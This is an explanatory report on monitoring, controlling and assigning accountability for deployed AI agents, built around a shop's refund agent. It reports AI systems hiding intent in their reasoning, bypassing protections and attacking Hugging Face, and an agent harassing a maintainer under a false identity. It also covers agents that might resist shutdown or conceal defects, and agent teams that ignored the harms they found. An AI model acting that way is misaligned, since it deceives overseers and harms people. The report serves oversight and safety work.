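Training can also make reasoning less informative. If developers penalise reasoning that looks bad, they reward reasoning that looks good, whether or not the model's behaviour improves. The Next Web reports that OpenAI has acknowledged the risk of models hiding their intent. Future models might also reason in internal numbers and leave no text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold. The first is that written reasoning exists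 and that complex tasks require it. The paper proposes that developers publish an indicator for each condition, so that outsiders can see which one fails first.

AISI has tracked some of these properties over time. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, drew on 25 expert interviews to set out how oversight could degrade. By December, pre-release testing by Taylor and colleagues had shown that many of the properties that support monitoring were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

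The decline may not be inevitable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) makes monitorability a training objective. If that works at scale, developers could partly choose how much useful reasoning their models' output contains. Customers would then need a way to compare developers, but the existing tests are open to dispute. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, a blog post by researchers who worked with one set of tests, argues that only some of them measure whether a monitor can detect harmful actions, while the others measure how well a model mentions what influenced its answer or spells out its steps.

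The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends treating reasoning monitors as one layer of protection among several. For the shop, this means that if the agent writes that it is giving in to a threat, that is good evidence of a problem, but reasoning that shows no sign of trouble is only weak evidence that all is well.

### Drift without a new version

The checks described so far look at one action or one case, but some problems show up only as trends over time. An agent's behaviour can change gradually, or drift, while its version number stays the same, because its memory fills up, its customers change or a supplier alters a tool. Richard and colleagues therefore conclude that some of the evidence for an agent has to be gathered while it is in service, and that an organisation has to keep revisiting its decision to deploy the agent.

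To detect drift, the shop needs a baseline, a measurement of normal behaviour. Suppose that in its first month the agent grants a refund in 60% of cases. It handles about 2,300 cases a week, so the weekly rate will vary by chance with a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 2,300) ≈ 1 percentage point

A week at 64% is four standard errors from the baseline and deserves a look. A week at 61% does not.

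An overall rate can hide a local problem. Suppose the false note concerns a courier who carries 5% of the parcels, and the refund rate on those parcels jumps from 60% to 80%. The overall rate rises by only one point, which looks like chance. In the courier's own cases, about 115 a week, the jump is more than four standard errors. Tracking each courier, product type and refund reason separately would therefore help, but it would also produce more false alarms. With 200 separate rates, chance alone will push one of them more than three standard errors from its baseline about every two weeks.

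Once the shop has found a change, it has to find the cause. It could run a fixed set of saved cases through the current agent and a copy with an empty memory, in a simulated shop, running each case several times because results vary. If their results differ, the memory is probably the cause. If their results match each other but differ from the original results, the model or a tool has probably changed. If all the results match, the most likely cause is a change in the customers.

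The shop has to re-baseline, or measure normal behaviour again, after any deliberate change. For example, if it extends its return period from 30 days to 60, more refunds will be correct, and the old 60% baseline will set off false alarms.

Resetting a monitoring baseline automatically is a mistake because it can hide gradual change. Suppose a shop's refund rate rises by half a point a week. No week stands out from the one before, and if the shop resets its baseline every month, each new baseline includes the latest rise. After eight weeks, the rate is four points above the original baseline. The shop should therefore keep the original figures, and a person should approve each new baseline after deciding that the change is acceptable.

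Richard and colleagues also want evidence to have defined expiry conditions and an owner. The shop could decide that its test results expire after three months, or once the agent has saved 500 new notes, and make the head of customer service responsible for renewing them.

### Cost, privacy and independence

Current practice is less orderly than this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST as AI 800-4, identifies obstacles to monitoring based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. The NIST report defines monitoring as any measurement of a system after it goes into at least partial operation, and divides it into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. For the shop, these range from whether refunds are still correct to whether the agent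 treats some groups of people worse than others.

The most basic obstacle is the lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods. Participants said it was often unclear what to measure and what to do when a monitor finds an anomaly. Standard tools are hard to build because a method that works for one use may not work for another. Human review does not grow as fast as the number of users. Companies under competitive pressure may give oversight a lower priority. When an agent runs across several firms' systems, its logs are scattered among them. Rao and colleagues collected these views without testing any methods, so their report is better evidence of what practitioners find hard than of which problems cause the most harm.

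They list both computing and staff as costs, and for a small operator staff are likely to be the larger one. If the shop pays $1,000 a month to run its model, monitoring at OpenAI's rate of 20% would add $200. Forty hours of staff time spent on false alarms would cost several times that, so a better second tier could easily save more than it costs.

Monitoring makes privacy harder to protect. A monitor for the refund agent reads customers' complaints, addresses and photographs, and logging them creates another record that someone could steal. Removing names may not be enough. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help an outsider identify its user. But removing details can also hide problems. If the shop removes email addresses from the log, nobody can tell from it that an email went to the wrong person.

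Ordinary software can compare each address with the one on the order and record only whether they match. The shop can then delete the address from the monitoring log and keep the full text only for cases that raise an alarm. It could no longer search the other cases for a problem it thinks of later, so it might also keep a small random sample of them in full.

A monitor's independence is partly technical and partly organisational. The handover tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a monitor built on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots. A different model is therefore a better judge, even if it's slightly less accurate on its own. Like the gateway's rules, the monitor's settings and the records it reads must be out of the agent's reach.

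A manager whose bonus depends on fast refunds has a reason to choose a threshold that produces few alarms, so the finance team could set the threshold instead. An absence of alarms could also mean that the monitor has stopped working. The finance team could test for this by adding a few invented harmful actions to the monitor's input each month, as the shop does with its approvers, and counting how many raise an alarm.

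## Accountability: who must answer, and with what evidence

When an alarm is genuine, somebody has to explain what the agent did and put it right. Suppose the refund agent doesn't check the refund history in the espresso machine case, and the shop refunds $240 on top of the earlier $30. A monitor can flag that the refunds exceed the price of the order. The shop still has to decide who owes an explanation, to whom, and what happens if the explanation is poor.

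### What accountability requires

People use the word "accountability" loosely. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review that found 113 conceptions of it in 217 articles about charities and similar organisations. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) offers a narrow definition that an outsider can check. In this definition, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a manager, a court or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

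In the refund case, the head of customer service could be the actor and the shop's directors could be the forum. The account would explain how the shop paid $270 on a $240 order. The directors could ask why nobody saw the total, decide that the approval screen was badly designed, and withdraw the agent until someone fixes it.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, since some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes them because the possibility of consequences separates a person who has to answer from one who volunteers information. Consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and they can come from someone other than the forum. For example, an audit office often has no power to punish anyone, but it can expose waste to a parliament that does.

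Several related ideas are easy to confuse with accountability:

| Term | Question | Possible answer in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Whose job was it? | The agent's builder was supposed to make it check earlier refunds |
| Liability | Who has to compensate whom under the law? | The shop may owe the customer for a false promise |
| Traceability | Can anyone reconstruct the events? | The log contains no lookup of the refund history |
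| Explanation | Why did it happen? | The prompt mentioned the refund history only for late deliveries |
| Accountability | Who has to answer to whom, and what may follow? | The head of customer service answers to the directors, who can withdraw the agent |

An organisation can have some of these without the others. Suppose the shop publishes a perfect log of every tool call, approval and payment, but the head of customer service has left without a replacement and complaints go to an address that no one reads. Anyone can find out exactly how the overpayment happened, but nobody has to justify it. Bovens makes the same point about open government, which gives forums information but does not guarantee that any forum will examine it.

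Control also differs from accountability. A manager who pauses the agent changes its behaviour without asking anyone to justify anything. Accountability concerns past actions, although people who expect to be questioned later may take more care now.

### Connecting an action to a person

The opposite failure occurs when a manager has to answer but lacks the evidence to do so. This can easily happen if the refund agent logs in with a clerk's account, because the records will show that the clerk handled 10,000 cases in a month. The agent needs its own identity and a verifiable link to whoever gave it authority.

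South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to create this link. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people sign in to one website with an account from another, or let an app read their calendar. Their design uses three tokens, which are signed digital statements:

1. The user's ID token identifies a person. An identity provider, such as the company that runs the person's email account, issues it.
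2. The agent's ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
3. The delegation token says that this person authorizes this agent. The person signs it, and it contains references to the other two tokens, the scope of the authority, and an expiry date or a way to revoke it.

The references can be hashes, which are short values computed from data. Practically any change to the data changes the hash, so an agent can't attach someone else's delegation token to its own identity without causing a mismatch.

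The head of customer service could sign a token that lets the refund agent return up to $200 to a customer's original card until Friday night. When the agent requests a refund, the payment provider checks the signature, both identities, the expiry date and the amount. A request for $210 fails unless it comes with a separate approval.

South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks ("handle refund complaints") from limits on resources ("read the orders table"). They recommend structured rules for resources and treat instructions in ordinary language only as guidance. An AI model can draft the rules from a person's wishes, but they warn that the person reviewing the draft can miss subtle errors. The design also creates a privacy risk, since an identity provider that handles every sign-in can track which services an agent uses.

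A delegation token shows that the agent could issue refunds in general, but not that anybody approved a particular one. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes newer protocols that provide evidence of specific approval. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for example, records a user's authorization as a signed mandate tied by hash to the contents of the transaction, so the approval covers only that transaction. It also returns a receipt.

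*Provable Authority* proposes another protocol, which checks agents and human staff against the same record of who may do what. Before a payment, the protocol reserves the amount against the overall limit so that two open cases can't both use the same remaining allowance. It then issues a single-use credential.

### What the record of a large refund should contain

Tokens establish authority at the time of payment, but a dispute may arise months later, after people with something to hide have had access to the log. A tamper-evident log makes changes detectable. One common method links each record to the one before it:

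hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the i-th record, H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two items together. If someone changes record 400 from $240 to $210, its hash and all later hashes no longer match.

Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash and hide the change. The shop can prevent this by sending the latest hash to its outside accountant each night. Rewriting an earlier record would then produce a hash that differs from the accountant's copy. Changes to the day's records before that night's hash is sent could still escape notice.

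The chain also can't show that a record was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything, so the shop needs to compare its log with the payment provider's receipts.

For the $210 refund that the agent should have requested, a useful record would contain the following:

| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Agent | Its identity, and the versions of its model, prompt, tools and memory |
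| Delegated authority | Who signed the delegation token, its limits and its expiry date |
| Request | The case, customer, order, amount, destination card and time |
| Basis | The order, courier and refund records as the agent received them, and the photograph |
| Rules | The version of the refund policy and the result of each check |
| Approval | The employee's identity, their signature on this exact refund, what the screen displayed, and how long they took |
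| Payment | The unique refund reference and the provider's receipt |
| Follow-up | The confirmation email, and any later complaint or correction |

The shop has to save the records as the agent received them because someone may correct the order later. It also needs a copy of the approval screen to tell whether the employee overlooked the earlier $30 or never had a chance to see it. The agent's written reasoning is worth keeping too, to compare with the other records, since it may not match what the agent did.

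### Working through a disputed refund

Now suppose a software company built the agent for the shop, using a model rented from an AI developer. The agent requests $240 and an employee approves it. The agent then emails the customer that $240 is the correct refund. Three weeks later the shop's finance team notices the total of $270 and charges $30 back to the customer's card. The customer objects, pointing to the email.

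| Party | What they controlled | What they could prove |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training and the version it supplied | Which version was running, and what limitations it had disclosed |
| Agent's builder | The prompts, tools, control loop and approval screen | Which release the shop was using, and whether tests covered partial refunds |
| Shop | The refund policy, order data, staff workload and decision to deploy | What its records contained that day, and what authority it had given the agent |
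| Approving employee | The decision to approve this refund | What they saw and how long they had, if the shop recorded it |
| Customer | What they told the shop | The photograph, the email, and a card statement listing both refunds |

The customer should be able to take the complaint to the shop without working out which component failed, because the shop chose the agent and sent the email in its own name. The shop then has to justify both the email and the charge. The customer may still lose, because people often have to return money paid to them by mistake.

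The shop can then use its record to decide who owes it an explanation. If the agent never looked up earlier refunds, the builder has to explain why the agent could request a payment without that check. If the lookup returned nothing because the refund records were a day late, the fault is in the shop's data.

If the lookup returned the $30 and the agent still asked for $240, the builder can run the saved case 100 times. Sixty failures would suggest a defect that ordinary testing should have found, while a single failure would suggest a rare error. If the error is rare, the main question is why no check on the total blocked the payment.

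The employee has to explain the decision if the screen displayed "total refunds: $270 on a $240 order". But if the employee had only 36 seconds for each decision, the manager who set that workload must also answer for it.

Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that an outsider can't tell who should answer for it. He describes four ways for a forum to deal with it:

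- Treat the organisation as one actor, as the customer does here.
- Hold the person at the top answerable for everyone below.
- Hold any member answerable for the whole group, which is quick but usually unfair.
- Judge each person on their own contribution.

Bovens considers individual judgment the most morally adequate, but it needs the most evidence. If the shop has kept only the approver's name, that employee is the easiest person to blame, however little they could have done. The employee also depends on records that the employer controls, which is another reason to keep the log's hashes outside the shop.

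### When agents hand work to other agents

The trail of authority gets longer when an agent delegates. South and colleagues describe a project management agent, Alice, that asks an accounting agent, Bob, for financial data. Alice passes on the limits its user set, and Bob replies with a structured version of them, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. The user or Alice then approves that version. Bob can also return a receipt for what it did.

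For this to work, each handover must leave the authority the same or narrow it. But if the refund agent has a $500 limit and gives each of two sub-agents a $500 limit, they could spend $1,000 between them, so all three must draw on one shared total.

Even a complete trail may not settle who caused an error. Suppose the refund agent asks a sub-agent whether the customer's history contains signs of fraud. The sub-agent correctly answers no and doesn't mention the $30, because the refund agent didn't ask about it. The refund agent concludes that the history contains nothing relevant and pays $240. Both agents stayed within their authority, and a better question or a fuller answer would have prevented the overpayment, but the tokens can't show whose job it was to check the total.

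*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether problems fall between agents in this way. In the main experiment, either one agent or a team of nine built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Catching 95% would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

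With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, programs built by teams had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than programs built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. A more capable model did not always have a larger gap. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

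Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why groups of bystanders may fail to help in an emergency. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often and so found fewer harmful results. When they did find one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent.

The researchers then tried several ways to close the gap. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably close it, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system didn't reliably close it either. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked on three of the five models and unevenly on the other two. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project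 manager.

The next table compares these arrangements with the ordinary team, averaged over the models. The last column gives the advantage that remains after adjusting statistically for whether any agent tested the complete program, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
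| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both | 32 | 12 |

These three behaviours account for most of the benefit of a safety lead but almost none of the benefit of the document. The researchers infer that the document makes agents more cautious in their own parts of the work.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than that for the benefit of a safety lead. The researchers assigned the team structures but not the behaviours, so something else could have caused both the extra testing and the better results. An AI model labelled the behaviours with each run's outcome in its input, although it had to quote evidence from the transcripts. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. All five models in the study were Anthropic's.

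The shop should make one agent responsible for the total refunded on each order and let it block a payment. This assigns responsibility within the team but doesn't create accountability, because the shop still needs a person to explain the failure if that agent misses the $30.

### What the law says about agents' acts

In law, an "agent" is traditionally a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. South and colleagues explain that a principal can be bound by an agent's "apparent authority", meaning that an outsider reasonably believes the agent has permission. How far this doctrine extends to AI agents is uncertain. If it does, the shop might be bound by its agent's promise of $240 to a customer, even if it had secretly set a $200 limit.

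In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known case about an AI system's statements, an airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered compensation. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, not as a separate agent, and held the airline responsible for the information there. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information rather than an agent that moved money, but its reasoning closely fits the refund agent's email.

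Suppliers may also have to answer for their systems. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, whose software screens applications for employers. In July 2024 a US federal court let a discrimination claim proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

Other rules cover mistakes by the person dealing with a machine. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, can release people from the effects of an error they made when using an automated system if it gave them no reasonable way to correct the error. This might protect a customer who mistypes an order number if the refund agent offers no chance to fix it.

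The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm that defective products cause to people, whether or not the manufacturer was negligent. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", and some summaries still do, but the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date.

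The definition of a product now includes software, so developers of AI systems can face the same strict liability as makers of physical goods (Product Law Perspective, 2026). Manufacturers can also be liable for a faulty update or weak cybersecurity, according to Taylor Wessing's *New product liability risks for AI products*. Liability for updates matters for agents because their software often changes after release.

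The directive would not help the shop recover its $30, because it protects people and covers harms such as injury and damage to property. It could matter if the agent told a customer that the cracked espresso machine was safe and the customer got an electric shock. The customer might then claim against the agent's builder, but a court would have to decide whether bad advice made the software defective. (The EU AI Act is separate and regulates AI systems before they cause harm.)

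Data protection law applies whenever an agent handles personal information. On 8 October 2026 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), announced that it had made enquiries to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about tests and deployments of agents. Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that in some cases agents had bypassed protections or reached outside systems such as Hugging Face. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that agents' autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance".

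Neely (2026) cautions in *AI agents* that the ICO is making enquiries, not imposing penalties, and has not found anyone in breach. The regulator also asked companies for evidence on matters such as logging and accountability. Rijo (2026) explains in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that this request created no binding rules, but that the answers will inform a statutory code.

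Deciding which company has to answer can be difficult. Data protection law gives the main duties to the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. This need not be the person who can pause the agent. A "processor" handles data on the controller's behalf. WiredGov's *New ICO 'Tech Futures' report on agentic AI* notes that controllers and processors may be harder to tell apart when several companies supply parts of one agent. The shop is probably the controller for its refunds, but if the model's developer also used customers' complaints to train new models, it could be a controller for that use.

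### Can an AI system itself be accountable?

All of these rules hold a person or an organisation accountable. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* states that agents are not legal entities and should not be treated as such, even if organisations try to blame them for errors. Some researchers still want to build agents that take part in accountability.

Cranefield and Oren argue that for this, a software agent would have to know which accounts it owes, keep the necessary information, answer questions, demand accounts from other agents and change its behaviour afterwards. They focus more on how agents give and interpret accounts, and how this shapes later behaviour, than on assigning blame. For example, the refund agent could ask a fraud-checking agent why it blocked a customer. If the answer was "three claims in a week" and two of those were the same claim logged twice, the fraud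 checker could lift the block and stop counting duplicates, without anyone being punished.

They also expect a rational software agent to put more effort into goals for which it could face sanctions. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) disputes that this describes today's systems. An employee who hides a mistake knows beforehand that it could end their career, but an AI model has no job or reputation to protect. Engineers can retrain the model or restrict its tools, but DeBardeleben regards this as engineering feedback, which changes the system without giving it a stake in the outcome. Even if the model can predict a penalty, it may have no reason to avoid it.

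The disagreement is about whether a consequence has to matter to the actor. If any change imposed after an unfavorable judgment counts, revoking the refund agent's payment key is a consequence and the agent meets Bovens's definition. But a shop also replaces a faulty card reader after a bad report, and nobody would call the card reader accountable. DeBardeleben's stricter reading therefore seems better for current agents. Cranefield and Oren's proposal remains useful, because an agent that can give a clear account makes it easier for a person to answer for what the agent did.

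Developers could try to give agents something to lose. DeBardeleben accepts that this is possible in principle but warns that an agent with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or conceal its defects. Either would weaken the controls the shop relies on.

DeBardeleben only partly accepts the view that company liability is enough, because liability affects an agent's actions only if the company turns it into precautions beforehand. One such precaution is to ensure that the process proposing an action is not the only one approving and auditing it. He also objects to saying that OpenAI's model "went rogue" when it attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had told it to pursue advanced hacking, reduced its refusals and relied on containment that failed, so an account of the incident has to start with their decisions.

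In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that some arrangements leave nobody who can be held accountable, however hard people try. They drew on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to identify 20 conditions that can produce this result, such as responsibility spread over too many people and an actor that can't bear consequences. They found 17 of these conditions in OpenClaw, an open-source agent system.

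One study examined an incident in which an OpenClaw agent attacked an open-source maintainer who had rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify its operator. The agent was therefore the only identifiable actor, and it could not be accountable.

Nguyen and colleagues chose a case with a well-documented failure, so the 17 conditions don't indicate how common such arrangements are. They argue only that accountability is impossible while an arrangement stays as it is, and they accept that people can change it. For example, if the project had accepted code only from agents with a delegation token tied to a verified person, the maintainer would have known whom to ask.

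The shop could create a smaller gap of this kind by accident. If the head of customer service left and the software kept renewing the agent's authority automatically, the agent would go on issuing refunds in the name of someone who no longer worked there. The shop can prevent this by requiring a current employee to sign each renewal. If nobody signs, the token expires on Friday night and the refunds stop.

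## Assurance cases that combine the evidence

The shop now has payment limits, monitors, a pause button and a log, and test results for each, but its directors still have to decide whether to let the refund agent run. An assurance case connects those results to the outcome the directors care about, in this case how much money the agent could lose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, health services and others have since adopted them.

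### The parts of a case

A case has the shape of a tree, with five kinds of parts:

- The top claim is the statement on which the decision depends.
- Sub-claims are smaller statements that together make the top claim true.
- Evidence, such as the results of pause drills, supports the lowest sub-claims.
- Assumptions are conditions that the case relies on without proving them, such as a manager being on duty at night.
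- A defeater is a reason why the argument could fail. It may cast doubt on a claim, on a piece of evidence or on the step between them.

The argument linking evidence to a claim is easy to omit. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example that puts evidence directly under the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". If the evidence were that the system had failed fifty hacking tests, the case would still need an argument for why it could not succeed at a different attack.

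### A case for the refund agent

If the directors can accept a loss of up to $15,000 a month, the top claim is "the refund agent will not cause a loss above $15,000 in a month".

Some of that loss comes from everyday errors. The agent issues about 6,000 refunds a month. If staff audit 1,000 of them and find four overpayments, the shop can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of refunds are overpaid. At an average overpayment of $60, everyday errors would cost at most about $3,600 a month.

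The greater danger is a fault that makes every refund wrong for hours. To limit the loss from such a fault, the assurance case has one branch for each of the four properties.

| Property | Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | The agent never pays out more than $1,000 in an hour | Engineers have verified the gateway's limit | Every refund passes through the gateway |
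| Monitoring | An alarm reaches the manager within three hours of the start of a burst | 60 invented bursts all raised an alarm in time | Real bursts look like the invented ones |
| Controllability | Refunds stop within an hour of the alarm | 60 surprise drills all succeeded | A manager is always on duty |
| Accountability | The same fault does not cause another burst that month | The agent has never restarted before the head of customer service explained a fault to the directors | The log is complete enough to reveal the cause |

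The argument is that a burst lasts at most four hours, costs at most $1,000 an hour and does not recur. If no unrelated fault causes another burst in the same month, then

loss ≤ $3,600 + 4 × $1,000 = $7,600

This is about half of what the directors can accept, so the case looks comfortable.

### Two defeaters

If the agent saves the false note about a courier, the note costs the shop $300 a day, which is too little to reach the hourly limit or set off the burst alarm. Over a month this adds $9,000, which brings the total to $16,600 and makes the top claim false.

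The shop can repair the case by checking each courier's refund rate every week. A jump of this size should show up within two weeks, by which time it has cost at most $4,200. The total is then $11,800. The repair adds the assumption that the errors are concentrated in a category the shop tracks.

The other defeater is the email telling a customer that a cracked espresso machine is safe to use. If the customer gets an electric shock, the compensation could far exceed $15,000. Neither the hourly limit nor any of the evidence about bursts applies to this email. Templates don't cover every email, and the shop can't cap the compensation it might owe for what an email says.

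The top claim should be narrowed to losses "through refunds", and emails need a separate case. The directors then need to know what the narrower claim leaves out, or they may mistake it for the original.

### How the four properties depend on one another

Removing one property at a time from the shop's case shows why the others can't make up for it.

| What is missing | What happens in a burst | Possible loss |
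|---|---|---|
| Nothing | It ends after four hours | $4,000 |
| The hourly limit | An agent making a tool call every two seconds completes 225 cases an hour, with a wrong $60 refund in each | $54,000 in four hours |
| Monitoring | Nobody notices until the end of the month | $720,000 |
| A working pause button | The alarm sounds, but the refunds continue | $24,000 a day |
| Accountability | Nobody has to find the cause, and the burst returns every day | $120,000 a month |

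These are worst cases, since a real fault would seldom make every refund wrong. But they show that even with a perfect limit, a fault is expensive if no one is watching, and that an alarm is of little use to a manager who can't stop the payments.

The properties also depend on one another for information. Koch and Wellbrock describe an invented purchasing agent that reads an out-of-date supplier record and sends a valid-looking order to a supplier the company has not approved. The company has a rule against this, but the system does not apply it when the agent sends the order. In another version, the agent waits for approval as it should, but the system does not record who gave it, so nobody can show that the purchase was acceptable even if it was.

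Adding controls doesn't necessarily help. In a third version, a rule blocks every supplier outside the catalogue, including one the company needs in an emergency.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) also treats the dimensions of trustworthiness as related. Its requirements for accountability include both logs that reveal tampering and a way for people to override the agent. Including the override makes sense because it would be unfair to hold a manager accountable for refunds that the manager couldn't stop an agent from issuing.

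A single fault can therefore defeat several branches at once. Suppose a software update misplaces a decimal point and lists a $24 milk jug at $240. The gateway allows a $240 refund because it does not exceed the listed price. The approver sees the same wrong price, the monitor compares the refund with it, and the log records it. The four checks are not independent because they all rely on one database. The shop could take the price from the payment provider's record of what the customer paid, which the update would not have changed.

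### Ten claims that evidence might support

Richard and colleagues likewise recommend narrowing claims about military agents until evidence can support them. They derive ten claims from seven of their eight assumptions, leaving out supervisability. The middle column below restates each claim for the shop, using a fraud-checking sub-agent for the last four.

| Claim | What it would mean for the shop | Main difficulty |
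|---|---|---|
| Bounded role | The agent handles refunds on the shop's own orders, under stated conditions | Opponents can change the conditions |
| Correct trajectories | Reviewers can recognise a bad step even when the refund is right | Review is costly, and AI judges make mistakes |
| Enforced constraints | The gateway checks risky actions before they happen | Broad goals are too vague to turn into rules |
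| Measured variation | Staff can tell a real change in behaviour from chance | A steady average can hide trouble in one kind of case |
| Diagnosis | Staff can trace a change to its source and judge whether it is justified | Few systems record where each memory came from |
| Correction | Deleting a false note also removes its effects, in time to matter | Harm continues until every copy is corrected |
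| Composition | Staff have measured how the two agents behave together | Methods for attacking whole systems are immature |
| Interfaces | Staff can observe and test the messages between agents | Messages in ordinary language have no fixed format |
| Attribution | Staff can trace an error to the agent that introduced it | Checks catch malformed messages but miss plausible false ones |
| Emergence | Staff notice new behaviour that only the combination produces | Nobody has validated the thresholds for raising an alarm |

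Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about how a whole system will behave. They say that, if the methods mature, evidence could support claims about bounded roles, correct trajectories, enforced constraints and measured variation.

The idea of a bounded role comes partly from self-driving cars, whose developers state the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. A battlefield is harder to describe in advance. The shop falls between the two, because it can list its products and refund rules but can't list every trick a fraudster might try.

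Evidence about trajectories is weaker than it may appear if it comes from AI judges. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. They consider such judges better suited to exploring and sorting cases than to certifying a system.

The refund agent currently works alone, so the shop can ignore the four claims about combinations. Adding a sub-agent would make those claims relevant, which is a reason to consider that step carefully. The verdict is provisional because many of the methods come from recent preprints and nobody has validated them for military command.

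### Why evidence needs an expiry date and an owner

Suppose the shop ran its 60 pause drills in March. In June the payment provider updates its software, and a pause no longer stops refunds already in the queue. The shop hasn't changed anything itself, so nobody thinks to repeat the drills. The assurance case still cites them, although they tested the system as it was before the update.

An expiry date would catch unannounced changes like this one, and an expiry condition such as "any change to the gateway" would catch those an engineer makes the day after a drill.

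Expired evidence also needs an owner who must either renew it or withdraw the claim that depends on it. The owner should have the authority to restrict the agent. Otherwise the operations manager could report every month that the drills are out of date while the agent keeps operating as before.

If every small change reopened the whole case, the shop would never finish it. Richard and colleagues suggest doing what is done for medical devices, where a plan can authorise a limited range of changes in advance. The shop might agree that lowering the $200 approval threshold needs no new evidence, while giving the agent a new tool does. They say it is still an open question how large a change in behaviour should trigger a new assessment.

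### Authority that shrinks when evidence lapses

An owner can forget to act, so it may be safer to connect the agent's permissions directly to the evidence. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a way to do this:

1. The person or organisation that authorises the agent sets a ceiling, which is the most the agent may ever do.
2. Software works out which evidence counts at the moment.
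3. It determines which claims that evidence supports.
4. It applies the organisation's policy to those claims and sets the agent's current authority, which can never exceed the ceiling.
5. If the authority has changed, it raises a version number. The gateway then rejects any action that the agent got permission for under an earlier number.

A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ)

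where Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Evidence can meet one condition and fail the other. For example, tests of a trading agent in calm markets may be recent and sound, but they don't apply during a crash. The agent's authority could then shrink to smaller trades, trades that a person approves, or recommendations only. Once suitable evidence is available again, the authority can grow back.

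The version number lets the gateway catch actions that were permitted before the agent's authority changed but haven't yet run. Suppose the agent gets permission for a $150 refund under version 41, and the payment joins a queue. The pause drills then expire, so the agent loses its authority to issue refunds alone, and the version becomes 42. When the refund reaches the front of the queue, the gateway rejects it because its permission is from version 41, and a person has to approve it.

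Shajari tested the design on a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. The tests covered shrinking authority, recovery and the rejection of out-of-date orders. They show that the software can follow its own rules in one setting, but Shajari does not claim they show that it prevents harm in other settings.

The design also depends on people listing in advance what each piece of evidence relies on. If nobody listed the payment provider's software as a condition of the pause drills, the June update would not change the agent's authority. After a lapse, staff would spend nearly seven hours a day approving all 200 or so refunds, at two minutes each, instead of about half an hour. That gives their manager a reason to extend the expiry date, so somebody else should set it.

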